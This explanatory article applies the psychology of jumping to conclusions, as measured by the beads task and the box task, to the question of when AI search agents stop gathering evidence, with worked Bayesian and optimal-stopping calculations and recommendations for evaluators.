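# Do AI Agents Gather Enough Evidence Before They Commit? Measuring Jumping to Conclusions

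## Jumping to conclusions in people and in AI agents

In psychology, jumping to conclusions means deciding on little evidence. Psychologists usually measure it with the beads task, in which a person sees coloured beads one at a time and chooses when to stop and say which jar they come from. AI agents are programs that can search, ask questions and run tests before they answer or act. They face the same choice at every step, whether to gather more evidence or commit.

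### One trial of the beads task

An experimenter shows a participant two jars, one with 85 orange beads and 15 black ones, the other with 85 black and 15 orange. The experimenter then hides the jars and draws beads one at a time from one of them. After each bead, the participant can say which jar the beads are coming from, which ends the trial, or ask for another bead. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) used a laptop version of this task in which the first three beads were orange and the fourth was black. All earlier beads stayed on the screen so that participants didn't have to rely on memory.

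Experimenters fix the sequence of draws beforehand, although it looks random, as Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015) explain in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?* Participants who get the same sequence therefore differ only in where they stop. There is also a maximum number of beads, unknown to participants, and anyone who reaches it has to decide. Each bead goes back before the next draw, which keeps the proportions constant, as the instructions in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* tell participants.

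The main measure is draws to decision, the number of beads a person sees before choosing. Many studies also classify anyone who decides after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions. This cut-off is a convention, and *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis* set the cut-off at a single bead. According to *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* (Klevjer and Pfuhl, 2023), researchers first used the task to study how people update probabilities, and only later let participants choose how many beads to see.

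Psychologists became interested in jumping to conclusions because of its possible role in delusions. In *Probabilistic judgements in deluded and non-deluded subjects*, Huq, Garety and Hemsley (1988) found that people with delusions asked for less information before deciding, and expressed more certainty, than psychiatric patients without delusions or healthy people. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* sets out the theory that people who explain a strange experience quickly, without considering the alternatives, may end up with a delusional explanation.

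Someone who draws few beads has not necessarily drawn too few. The standard finding is that one group draws fewer beads than another, and Van Der Leer, Hartig and colleagues point out in *Delusion proneness and 'jumping to conclusions'* that this leaves open whether anyone's evidence gathering was suboptimal. The claim that someone stopped too early is stronger, because it means they committed while the expected gain from more evidence still outweighed what it took to get it. Over-searching is the opposite, continuing after more evidence is no longer worth gathering. To tell from a bead count whether someone did either, one has to calculate how many draws were worthwhile for the jars used.

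### How an agent gathers evidence

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a question with an answer. On its own it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, acts on that text. The model writes a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format, such as a search command with a query. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. A search agent is a language model that answers questions by issuing queries and reading the results over several steps. Its trace is the full record of its reasoning, queries, results and answer.

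*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a simple form that is still in use. The model writes a thought, which changes nothing outside the text, and then an action. The harness sends back an observation, and the model writes its next thought. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the agent could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. The agent commits when it calls finish, and nothing in the loop prevents it from doing so before it has gathered enough evidence.

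Much of this work uses question sets meant to require more than one page. The best known is HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which has about 113,000 questions. One asks for the previous band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" came out. The page on Mother Love Bone leads to the singer Andrew Wood, and a page about another album gives his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Wood is the "bridge entity", whom a reader has to identify before looking for the earlier band. Yang and colleagues put 18,089 mostly single-step questions into the training portion and judged 92% of the questions in the development set to be truly multi-step, so an agent that answers after one page has sometimes read enough.

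Here is an invented trace for a question of this type: in what year was the architect of the Harrow Lane Library born?

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the architect, then the birth year. | Search: "Harrow Lane Library architect" | Local-history page: "Edwin Marsh (b. 1868) drew up plans for the library, which opened in 1911." |
| 2 | The architect is Edwin Marsh, born in 1868. | Finish: "1868" | None |

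The answer is wrong even though the page is accurate. Marsh did draw up plans, but the council rejected them and built a design by Ada Collin, who was born in 1874. One more search, for the council's records, would have shown this. The agent answered after one piece of evidence, so its draws to decision is one.

If the council had built Marsh's design, the agent's trace would have been the same, but its answer would have been correct. So whether the agent stopped too early depends on how often a page like this one misleads, how much a wrong answer matters, and how much effort a second search takes, not on whether 1868 is right.

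This agent's stopping rule is implicit in the model's behaviour, and no one needs to have written it. Training shapes the rule in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it learns to produce similar text. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,000 traces that ended in correct answers. Selecting by the answer also lets in lucky traces, and would let in the version of the library trace in which Marsh's design won. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or result is right. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses HotpotQA as a training task. Its agent can query a local copy of Wikipedia, and a program extracts the agent's final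 answer and standardises its capitals and spacing before scoring it.

### From beads to tool calls

| Beads task | Agent | In the library trace |
|---|---|---|
| Jar | Hypothesis | Marsh or Collin as the architect |
| Bead | Search result or other observation | The local-history page |
| Draw | Tool call | The one search |
| Naming a jar | Giving the answer or taking the action | Finishing with 1868 |

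The correspondence is rough, and anyone who counts tool calls as though they were beads will run into trouble.

First, an agent writes its own queries. A person who suspects the orange jar cannot ask for orange beads, but an agent that has settled on Marsh can keep searching for Marsh. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each query back to where it first appeared. For every model it examined, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. Twenty such queries may provide less evidence than two well-chosen ones.

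Search results are also not independent draws. Web pages copy one another, so five pages that repeat one press release amount to roughly one bead. The order of results can also affect an agent's answer, whereas with beads that go back into the jar, only the number of each colour matters. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of fictional documents and gave agents two versions of the same first page of results, swapping only the positions of the document that supported the right answer and the one that supported the wrong answer. Putting the wrong one on top raised adoption of the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models (of ten) where they detected an effect. The effect mostly vanished when the models received all the evidence in full at the start, but those models also no longer had to use calls to open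 documents, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

Another difficulty is that an agent may already have the answer before it searches, whereas in the beads task nobody can know the jar in advance. Language models absorb a great deal of Wikipedia during training, and Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026) found in *GRASP* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 39.5% of their HotpotQA questions exactly right with no documents. In the earlier *ReAct* experiments, the model scored 28.7% on HotpotQA when it answered directly and 27.4% when it used the search loop. The problem persists on harder questions. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, *LiveBrowseComp* found that MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. An answer after zero searches can therefore be either a guess or a sound decision based on strong prior knowledge,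 and the number of tool calls does not distinguish the two.

Step limits also make it hard to tell whether an agent chose to stop. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the loop as ending when the model finishes or runs out of allowed iterations. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA. Xiao and Yu allowed three tool calls in their experiment on result order and eight or twelve in their others, then forced a final answer. An agent that answers after the last of three allowed calls reveals very little about its stopping rule. The beads task also has a limit, but participants who don't know the limit can't plan around it, so evaluators should record whether the agent could plan around its own. Even when forced to answer, GLM-5 declined to pick a candidate in 89% of trials in the three-call experiment, an option the standard beads task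 does not offer.

Finally, some tool calls advance the task instead of gathering evidence, so they don't count as draws. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) make this distinction in *Before Agents Decide*, using a Rubik's Cube as their example. Rotating the whole cube reveals a hidden side without changing the puzzle, while turning one face changes it. They treat committing as another option, a "null action" that gathers no evidence and uses no resources. The distinction is hard to measure because a tool call doesn't show its purpose. Opening a file may be a check or the first step of an edit. Liu and colleagues want traces to record which decision was pending and what the agent expected to learn.

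### Errors that resemble stopping too early

When an agent gives a wrong answer after a short search, the cause is often something that a longer search would not fix.

An agent can gather plenty of evidence and still choose it poorly. If the library agent runs twelve searches and all of them are about Edwin Marsh, none can expose its mistake. Xiao and Yu produced something close to this by adding a line to the question in which the user suggests a wrong answer and asks the agent to check it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of trials in which any opposing document appeared in the results fell by 41 points, and accuracy fell by 42. In the 66 trials where the model opened an opposing document, it never went along with the user's suggestion, so the fault lay in what it retrieved. Only a count of calls alongside these figures would show how much of that came from bad queries and how much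 from quitting early.

Some wrong answers come from reasoning poorly about good evidence rather than from gathering too little. Jenkins and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from their own search system. Six came from faults in the dataset. Of the other 44, only 8 came from failing to retrieve the right material, and in 23 the system had enough evidence to answer correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it picked the most prominent candidate, or relied on what the model had learned in training instead of what the page said.

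The result-order experiment shows both patterns. Anthropic's Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document with the right one, but it did so in 43% of the 142 trials where it left that document unopened. This is at least compatible with stopping too early. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them. Telling a model like this to look harder can make it less accurate. In a separate exploratory test, Xiao and Yu instructed the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, and MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

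The literature on agents confusingly uses "premature commitment" for several of these things. *CAVEAT* (2026) applies it to shopping agents that had found the best product and then ruled it out, most often because they confused the list price with the price the customer would pay. In 13 of the 19 settings where this happened, another run handled the decisive fact correctly and succeeded. This is mostly a failure of inference, since the agents had already found the product. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), the phrase means settling early on one interpretation in a way that prevents useful revision, which an agent can do while it continues to make tool calls. Commitment in the plain sense, the step at which an agent stops gathering evidence and answers or acts, is easier to find in a trace.

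Overconfidence concerns the confidence an agent reports, which is separate from when it stops searching. An agent can search for as long as it should, find two sources that disagree, and still state its answer as 99% certain. It can also stop after one page and admit that it is guessing. An online version of the beads task, *Jumping to conclusions*, measures the two separately by asking participants after every bead which jar they think it is, how confident they are, and whether they want to submit or see another bead. The agent prompt in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does much the same on HotpotQA by having the model write, at every step, an action and a separate probability that it will eventually solve the task from its current state. That probability is a forecast about the whole run, so a high number early on may only mean that the agent expects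 the next few searches to go well.

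## Working out how much evidence is enough

If the contents of both jars are known, an evaluator can calculate exactly how many beads are worth drawing. That number depends on how much information each bead provides and on the size of the penalty for each draw relative to the reward for a right answer.

### From beads to probabilities

Suppose the jars are the 85:15 pair and each is equally likely before the first bead. A jar's posterior probability is its probability given the beads drawn so far. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, we multiply each jar's starting probability by the chance that it would produce those beads. The orange jar's posterior probability is its product divided by the sum of the two products.

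After one orange bead, the probability that the beads come from the mostly orange jar is (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15), or 85%. The two starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. Two orange beads give 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or 97.0%, and three give 0.6141 / 0.6175, or 99.5%.

The calculation is no harder with mixed colours, because an orange bead and a black one cancel out and only the difference between the two counts matters. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* gives the formula. If q is the share of the majority colour and one colour leads by d beads, the posterior for that colour's jar is 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^d). In the sequence that So and Kwok used, the fourth bead is black and lowers the posterior from 99.5% to 97.0%, the same as after two beads. A participant who stops at bead four therefore has no better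 evidence than one who stops at bead two, despite having twice as many draws to decision.

### When to stop drawing

A posterior of 97% doesn't determine whether to stop gathering evidence. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts the wartime history of this problem. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better, and the standard method fixed the number of test firings in advance, say 1,000. A captain objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

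In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) set out sequential testing as a way to decide when there is enough evidence. After each observation, the tester accepts one of two hypotheses if the posterior has reached the cut-off for that hypothesis, and otherwise takes another observation. With the two jars, this means stopping when one colour leads by a set number of beads.

The accuracy of such a rule is the posterior at that lead. To find the average number of draws for a lead of two, we can group the beads into pairs. The beads in a pair match with probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745, and a match ends the trial. Otherwise the colours are level again. The trial therefore takes 1/0.745 = 1.34 pairs on average, or 2.68 draws.

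Each draw moves the count towards the true jar by an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 beads. If trials stop at a lead of three, 99.5% end three beads towards the true jar and the rest end three beads towards the other jar, so the average final count is 2.97 beads towards the true jar. Dividing 2.97 by 0.70 gives an average of 4.24 draws per trial.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each draw deducts a fixed amount. Waiting for a lead of two instead of one raises accuracy by 12.0 percentage points and takes 1.68 more draws on average, so it is worthwhile if the deduction per draw is less than 0.120/1.68, or about 0.071. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two adds only 2.5 points and takes 1.55 more draws, so it is worthwhile only if the deduction is below about 0.016.

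| Stop at a lead of | Accuracy | Average draws | Best when a draw costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50.0% | 0 | more than 0.35 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 1 | 0.071 to 0.35 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 0.016 to 0.071 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 0.003 to 0.016 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 0.0006 to 0.003 |

At a price of 0.05 per bead, for example, rules that stop at a lead of one, two or three beads earn 0.80, 0.84 and 0.78 after costs. The lead-of-two rule earns the most, and it stops after exactly two beads in 74.5% of trials. An ideal decision-maker would therefore meet the usual criterion for jumping to conclusions in about three-quarters of trials.

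If drawing another bead carries no penalty, the conclusion reverses. Stopping early is then never better than continuing, and it is equally good only when the remaining beads could not change which answer is more likely. The classic task doesn't specify a penalty, so an evaluator has to assume one to have a standard for how many draws are enough.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as the sequential rule's needs fewer observations on average. The saving over a fixed sample can be large. Someone who has to choose the number of beads in advance needs five to get past 97%, while the sequential rule uses an average of 2.68. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, derive bounds on this saving when evidence arrives as a continuous noisy signal.

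### Harder jars

With 60:40 jars, each bead is much weaker evidence. A lead of two gives a posterior of only 69.2%. A lead of eight gives 96.2%, so reaching 97% takes a lead of nine, which requires about 43 draws on average. So and Kwok's 60:40 sequence has 20 beads, and a participant who insisted on 97% would never reach it. The posterior peaks at 91.9% after the fourteenth bead, when blue leads by six, and ends at 83.5%.

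*Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis* (Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues, 2019) added explicit point deductions for gathering evidence to this version, and replaced the beads with black and gold fish from two lakes. Participants could see at most 20 fish. They won 100 points for a right answer and lost 100 for a wrong one. On the sequences in the experiment, the ideal agent took all 20 fish when there was no deduction. It took 3.5 on average when the deduction was 5 points for each fish after the first, and only one when the deduction grew by 5 points with every fish.

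The middle case agrees with the arithmetic above. The gap between right and wrong is 200 points, so 5 points is 0.025 of that gap. For 60:40 jars, a lead of two is best when this fraction is between about 0.018 and 0.032. Deciding at that lead is the best available choice, but it has a 30.8% chance of being wrong, so it would seem hasty to someone who looked only at the error rate.

### The value of the next piece of evidence

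The general idea behind these prices is the value of information, which is how much having the evidence first improves the expected result of a decision. Evidence is worth gathering when its value exceeds its cost. The 85:15 jars show an easy way to misapply this rule.

Suppose a participant has seen one orange bead and may draw only one more. If the second bead is orange, the participant should choose the orange jar. If it is black, the two jars are equally likely, and orange is as good a guess as any. The second bead is therefore worth nothing, because the participant can give the same answer either way and accuracy stays at 85%. But if the participant could draw without limit at a cost of 0.05 per bead, the second bead would be worth drawing. It has a 0.255 probability of levelling the colours, and a third bead would then raise accuracy from 50% to 85%. As Averbeck (2015) explains in *Theory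 of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, a draw has an immediate cost but no immediate reward, and all of its benefit comes from the choices that follow.

An evaluator who asks only whether one more search would have improved the answer will therefore approve some stops that came too early. The evaluator should compare stopping with the best plan that begins with one more search.

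The amount of information gained is not a good substitute for value either. The second bead removes about 0.2 bits of uncertainty on average, even though it can't change the answer by itself. In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) simulated foragers that maximised reward and others that maximised information. The reward-seekers earned slightly more on average, but their earnings varied more. A standard for enough evidence has to specify whether the goal is reward or information, and the calculations here use reward.

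### Planning with a step limit

When there is a limit on draws, one can find the best plan by dynamic programming, which means starting at the end and working back. At the limit the agent must answer, so its position is worth the larger of the two posteriors. One draw earlier, the agent can answer now or pay for a draw and land in one of two positions whose worth is already known. Repeating this back to the first bead gives the right choice everywhere. If p is the posterior for one jar after n draws and c is the price, the value of the position is

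V(n, p) = max { p, 1 − p, −c + average of V(n + 1, p′) },

where p′ is the posterior after the next bead and the average is over its possible colours.

With the 85:15 jars and a price of 0.05 per draw, whether an agent should draw again after one orange bead depends on its limit, so it matters whether the agent knew that limit. If the limit is two beads, drawing again is worth 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, and the agent should answer at once for 0.85. If the limit is three, a tie after the second bead is worth 0.80 because the agent can still draw a third. Drawing again is then worth 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.80 − 0.05, or about 0.877, so the agent should draw.

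Researchers have put agent search in the same form. *Stop-RAG* (2025) treats repeated document retrieval as a series of choices to stop or continue, up to a maximum number of rounds. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) defines the best search agent as the one that maximizes success rate minus a penalty for tool calls. The same form allows other objectives. Some mistakes can be given larger losses than others, which moves the cut-offs. Discounting can replace the penalty for each step, so that the reward shrinks as the search goes on.

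### Forcing an answer when there is no exact optimum

The objective for a search agent can be written down but not computed, because nobody knows how probable a given web page would be if Marsh rather than Collin had designed the library, and pages are not independent draws. The important quantity is how often the agent would be right if it answered at each point, and an evaluator can still estimate that.

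To do this, the harness lets the agent run on each question up to a generous limit and saves the trace. It then returns to the state before the first search, after the first search, after the second, and so on. At each point it takes the tools away and requires an answer from what the agent has gathered. Repeating this several times per point over many questions gives a success rate for each stopping point. Subtracting a penalty for each search gives the net value of stopping there. The numbers below are invented and use a penalty of 0.04 per search.

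| Searches before the forced answer | Success rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.62 |

If an agent always makes the same number of searches, three is best. Always stopping after one loses 0.17 by stopping too early, and always stopping after five loses 0.06 by stopping too late. As with the beads, the second search isn't worthwhile on its own, but it leads to a third that is.

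*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves that such a loss is exactly the sum of the losses from each wrong choice between stopping and continuing, up to the step where the agent stops. The loss from a wrong choice is how much more the better choice would have gained. The agent that stops after five searches loses 0.02 by continuing after the third and 0.04 by continuing after the fourth. On an uneven path, an agent can make both errors in one run by continuing past a good stopping point and then stopping before a better result returns.

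The hardest part in practice is finding out what would have happened if the agent had continued. Cutting a finished run short shows only whether the agent could have stopped sooner. To find out whether it stopped too soon, the evaluator has to make it continue, for instance by having the harness refuse its first attempts to finish. Whether the agent should continue also depends on how well it searches. An agent that would only keep searching for Edwin Marsh is right to stop, even though a better searcher should go on.

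Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, used only the first half of the method. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, shortened its run one search at a time, and looked for the fewest searches that still gave a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches where 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. The calculation excludes runs that stopped too early and failed, so the excess can never be negative and the test can detect only over-searching. Xie and colleagues note that it leaves out questions the model got wrong, and they don't use it as their main measure.

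It also counts lucky guesses as sufficient evidence. When an agent follows the ideal lead-of-two rule on the 85:15 jars, a forced guess before any bead is drawn is right half the time, and the method then records that no beads were necessary. Across all correct trials, the method would put the evidence needed at about 0.6 draws on average, while the rule took 2.68. It would therefore mark the rule as wildly over-searching, even though no rule does better at a price of 0.05 per draw. Repeating the forced answers and averaging them, rather than taking the first correct one, removes most of this problem.

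Hindsight can also make continuing look better than it is. *CASE* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small controller to decide when agents that answer questions about long videos should stop looking. The training signal compares the loss from answering now with the lowest loss at any later point in the same recorded run. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, plus a penalty for the tokens used (the units of text and image data a model processes). It is correct to look beyond the next step, but this method picks the best later point with knowledge of which answers turned out right, which a real agent doesn't have when it chooses. The true value of continuing is an average over what might happen, and Du and colleagues describe their version as a substitute for it. Because the recorded runs end where the original agents stopped, the controller can make an agent stop sooner but never later.

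Their experiments also show that forcing an answer can change the result by itself. The controller's forced answers had to be one of the multiple-choice options. With the controller, average accuracy was 0.67 to 4.58 points higher than the original agents' on three question sets, and token use fell by more than half. But when the original agents also had to choose one of the options at the end of their full runs, stopping early lowered accuracy by 1.92 points. The gain came from the answer format, so an evaluator should use the same forced-answer step at every point, including the last.

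### Comparing with a fixed number of steps

An agent might come close to the best average number of searches without responding to its evidence. The fixed-step baseline tests for this by stopping after the same number of steps on every question, whatever the agent has found.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) generated medical conversations with 20 questions and answers each. A separate model attempted a diagnosis from every partial conversation, which gave a success rate at each point. The model under test read one question and answer at a time and chose when to stop. The baseline stopped at the tested model's mean stopping step. If that mean wasn't a whole number, the baseline stopped at the step below in some cases and the step above in others, to keep the same average.

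Without further training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, did about as well as the fixed-step rule on the main test set and worse on a second set, made up of dermatology cases. Its choice of when to stop therefore gave no advantage over stopping after a fixed number of steps. This is little evidence about larger models, but the same comparison can be made for any of them.

Liu, Qu and colleagues also report how often a model stops at the "optimal" point, which they define as the first step where the success rate jumps by at least 50%. They exclude conversations without such a jump, so the measure is clear when one answer decides the diagnosis but leaves out cases where evidence builds up gradually.

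The beads task shows how much good timing can improve accuracy. The lead-of-two rule averages 2.68 draws and is right 97.0% of the time. A fixed-step baseline matches that average by drawing two beads in about a third of trials and three in the rest, and is right 91.1% of the time. The six-point difference comes entirely from stopping sooner when the beads agree and later when they don't.

A second baseline that always stops at the best fixed step, which is three searches in the invented table, is also worth running. It tests whether the agent searches about the right amount overall, while the baseline at the agent's own average tests its timing. Du and colleagues chose their fixed stopping points on one set of videos and scored them on another. A step picked as the best and scored on the same data will look better than it is.

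### What to report

A report should first give draws to decision, the number of draws an agent makes before it commits, as a distribution as well as an average, and should state what counts as a draw. Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, subtracted the optimal number of draws from the actual number. The sign of the difference shows whether sampling stopped too early or too late, but the average can hide errors, because an agent that stops two draws early on half its questions and two draws late on the rest averages zero.

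The posterior at decision measures how strong the evidence was when the agent stopped. In the beads task, it can be calculated directly with Bayes' rule. For a search agent, the nearest equivalent is the forced-answer success rate at the stopping point, preferably with a strong separate model giving the answers. The agent's stated confidence can't replace this measure. Comparing the measure with the agent's actual accuracy helps separate sampling from inference. If the evidence supported 97% accuracy and the agent was right 80% of the time, the missing 17 points came from how it used the evidence.

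An evaluation should report the loss from stopping early separately from the loss from stopping late, both in units of the value of a right answer and at a stated price per draw. These losses are more informative than the number of draws, because missing the best stopping point by several draws can reduce the expected gain very little. Lu and colleagues' participants drew too few beads when draws were free or cheap and too many when they were expensive, but still earned 94% of the best possible expected gain on average.

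The evaluator has to choose how heavily to penalize each draw. Xie and colleagues argue that no universal threshold for over-searching exists, because a casual question and a medical diagnosis justify different amounts of effort. An evaluator can report the losses under several penalties, and can also plot accuracy against the average number of draws. For the 85:15 jars, the ideal rules lie on a curve through 85.0% accuracy at one draw, 97.0% at 2.68 and 99.5% at 4.24. An agent below the curve is wasting evidence or stopping at the wrong times, whatever the penalty, but an agent on the curve may only be weighing each draw differently from the evaluator.

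Dividing tokens or draws by correct answers loses this distinction. Xie and colleagues' main measure is tokens per correct response, with a penalty added for each search. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 722 with no searches to 3,527 with a limit of one, although accuracy improved by 2.45 points. In the beads task, draws per correct answer are 2.77 for a lead of two, 1.18 for a lead of one and zero for a blind guess, so an agent minimising this ratio would never draw a bead.

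## What the tests on people measured and where they misled

On average, people with psychosis, a group of conditions that often involve delusions or hallucinations, decide after seeing fewer beads than other people do. Psychologists agree much less about why, and some low bead counts may not reflect haste.

### How large the difference is

The 1988 study by Huq, Garety and Hemsley, which began this line of research, used 85:15 jars, as Ross and colleagues describe. The researchers didn't calculate in advance how many participants they needed, and the testers weren't blind to diagnosis. According to *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015), most later studies had the same two weaknesses.

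In a meta-analysis of 55 studies, Dudley and colleagues combined the results into one overall estimate for each comparison. When a study reported results for more than one jar ratio or cut-off, they preferred those from 85:15 jars and the two-bead cut-off.

| Comparison | Difference in beads drawn | Share deciding within two beads |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and no diagnosis | 1.4 fewer (33 studies) | 48% and 29% (22 studies) |
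| Psychosis and other mental health problems | 1.7 fewer (13 studies) | 61% and 28% (4 studies) |
| Psychosis with and without current delusions | 0.6 fewer (8 studies) | Not pooled as shares |

*Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* (Taylor, Hutton and Dudley, 2014) cites an earlier estimate that 40 to 70% of people with delusions decide within two beads, against 10 to 20% of other people. The pooled figure for people without a diagnosis is 29%, well above that 10 to 20%. A two-bead cut-off would therefore flag 29% of people without a diagnosis, and it would miss about half of those with psychosis. An evaluator who labels an agent hasty because it made two tool calls would be relying on a similarly weak signal.

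The difference between the groups seems real. Nearly 90% of the 33 studies in the largest comparison found that people with psychosis drew fewer beads, even though 31 of the 33 were too small to detect a medium-sized difference reliably. The link between haste and delusions is less certain. *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) found that people with schizophrenia but no current delusions were no hastier than healthy people, while people whose delusions came from other illnesses were as hasty as those with schizophrenia and delusions. That suggests haste goes with delusions rather than with schizophrenia. But if haste drives delusions, people with worse delusions should draw fewer beads. Across 18 studies, Dudley and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.10) between the severity of delusions and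 the number of beads drawn, with a margin of error that included zero.

### People who are prone to delusions but not ill

Some healthy people agree with many delusion-like statements on a questionnaire, for example that there is a conspiracy against them. If haste contributes to delusions, these people might also draw fewer beads. Ross and colleagues obtained the raw data for 38 samples, 2,238 participants in total, so that selective reporting in the published papers could not distort the result. The correlation between questionnaire score and beads drawn was again −0.10, so the score accounts for about 1% of the variation in draws. A larger review, *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), covered 42 studies and 7,604 people and found no meaningful relationship, although people with current delusions were still hastier than the general population.

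So and Kwok found the reverse of the expected pattern among healthy participants.

| Group | 85:15 jars: average draws | Within two beads | 60:40 jars: average draws | Within two beads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with delusions (28) | 1.75 | 93% | 2.32 | 79% |
| Delusion-prone (35) | 5.20 | 20% | 9.26 | 9% |
| Not delusion-prone (32) | 4.03 | 53% | 6.75 | 25% |

The first two beads in the last row's sequence were both orange, which makes the orange jar 97% likely, so the 53% there isn't evidence of poor judgement. The patients' results on the 60:40 jars are more worrying. The first bead there was blue and the second red, so the mostly blue jar was 60% likely for anyone who stopped after one bead and 50% likely for anyone who stopped after two. The delusion-prone group drew about four more beads on the harder jars than on the easier ones, while the patients drew only 0.57 more. An agent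 test also needs both easy and hard items, because a count that stays low when the evidence gets weaker is much stronger evidence of jumping to conclusions than a low count on easy items.

### Opening boxes instead of drawing beads

In the Information Sampling Task, the participant sees a grid of covered boxes, each hiding one of two colours. They open as many as they like and then say which colour is in the majority. In one condition the prize stays the same however many boxes they open, and in another it shrinks with each box. The usual measure is the probability that the participant's choice is right, given the boxes they opened.

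That probability depends on an assumption about the boxes that are still closed. A common formula treats each closed box as a fair coin flip, whatever the open ones have shown. Suppose someone opens five of 25 boxes and all five are blue. Blue then needs at least eight of the remaining 20 for a majority, which has a probability of 86.8% under this formula. But a participant might reasonably think that some grids are mostly blue and others mostly yellow. If every possible number of blue boxes was equally likely at the start, a blue majority is now 99.3% likely. The formula would then make a careful participant look impulsive. An evaluator who gives agents a task like this should tell them how the grids are made and calculate the probability from that process.

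*Beads Task vs. Box Task*, by Balzan, Ephraums and colleagues, avoided the ambiguity by adapting the task to show the ratio, such as 80:20, on screen. It also introduced a score called deviation from the optimal solution. With 20 boxes of one colour and five of the other, finding six of the same colour proves which colour is the majority, so the paper treated six as optimal and anything lower as jumping to conclusions. This standard is too strict, because three matching boxes and no others already give a posterior of 99.1%, and five give 99.99%. The score measures distance from certainty, which is the right standard only when opening more boxes has no downside.

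### When a low count has another cause

Participants may decide early because they misunderstood the task, and this is the first alternative to check. Balzan and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which over half the participants didn't realise that all the beads came from one jar, and these participants were more likely to decide early. Someone who thinks the question is which jar *this* bead came from has no reason to ask for another. In Balzan and colleagues' own experiment with 100 students, 30 decided within two beads, 19 of them after the first. Nobody stopped after one box in the box task, where the grid makes it obvious that there is more to see.

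Some of So and Kwok's patients also seem to have been confused. On the 85:15 jars, six of the 28 patients chose the wrong jar, but only two patients saw more than two beads. At least four of the six must therefore have chosen the mostly black jar after seeing only orange beads. Haste can't explain that, because even one orange bead pointed to the right jar.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the whole difference between groups. If it did, practice should shrink the difference, but Dudley and colleagues found a larger difference in studies with practice or repeated trials. In those studies the odds of an extreme response were 6.7 times higher in psychosis than in healthy people, compared with 3.0 times higher in studies without them. A large German study, *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* (Pytlik, Soll and colleagues, 2020), gives some support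 to the misunderstanding explanation. It gave 300 patients and 51 healthy people a version of the task with fish from two ponds. An assistant checked that each participant understood, and reminded them after every fish to consider all the fish so far. Of the patients, 53% decided within two fish, compared with 41% of the healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few healthy participants, the result is also compatible with patients having three times the odds of deciding that early.

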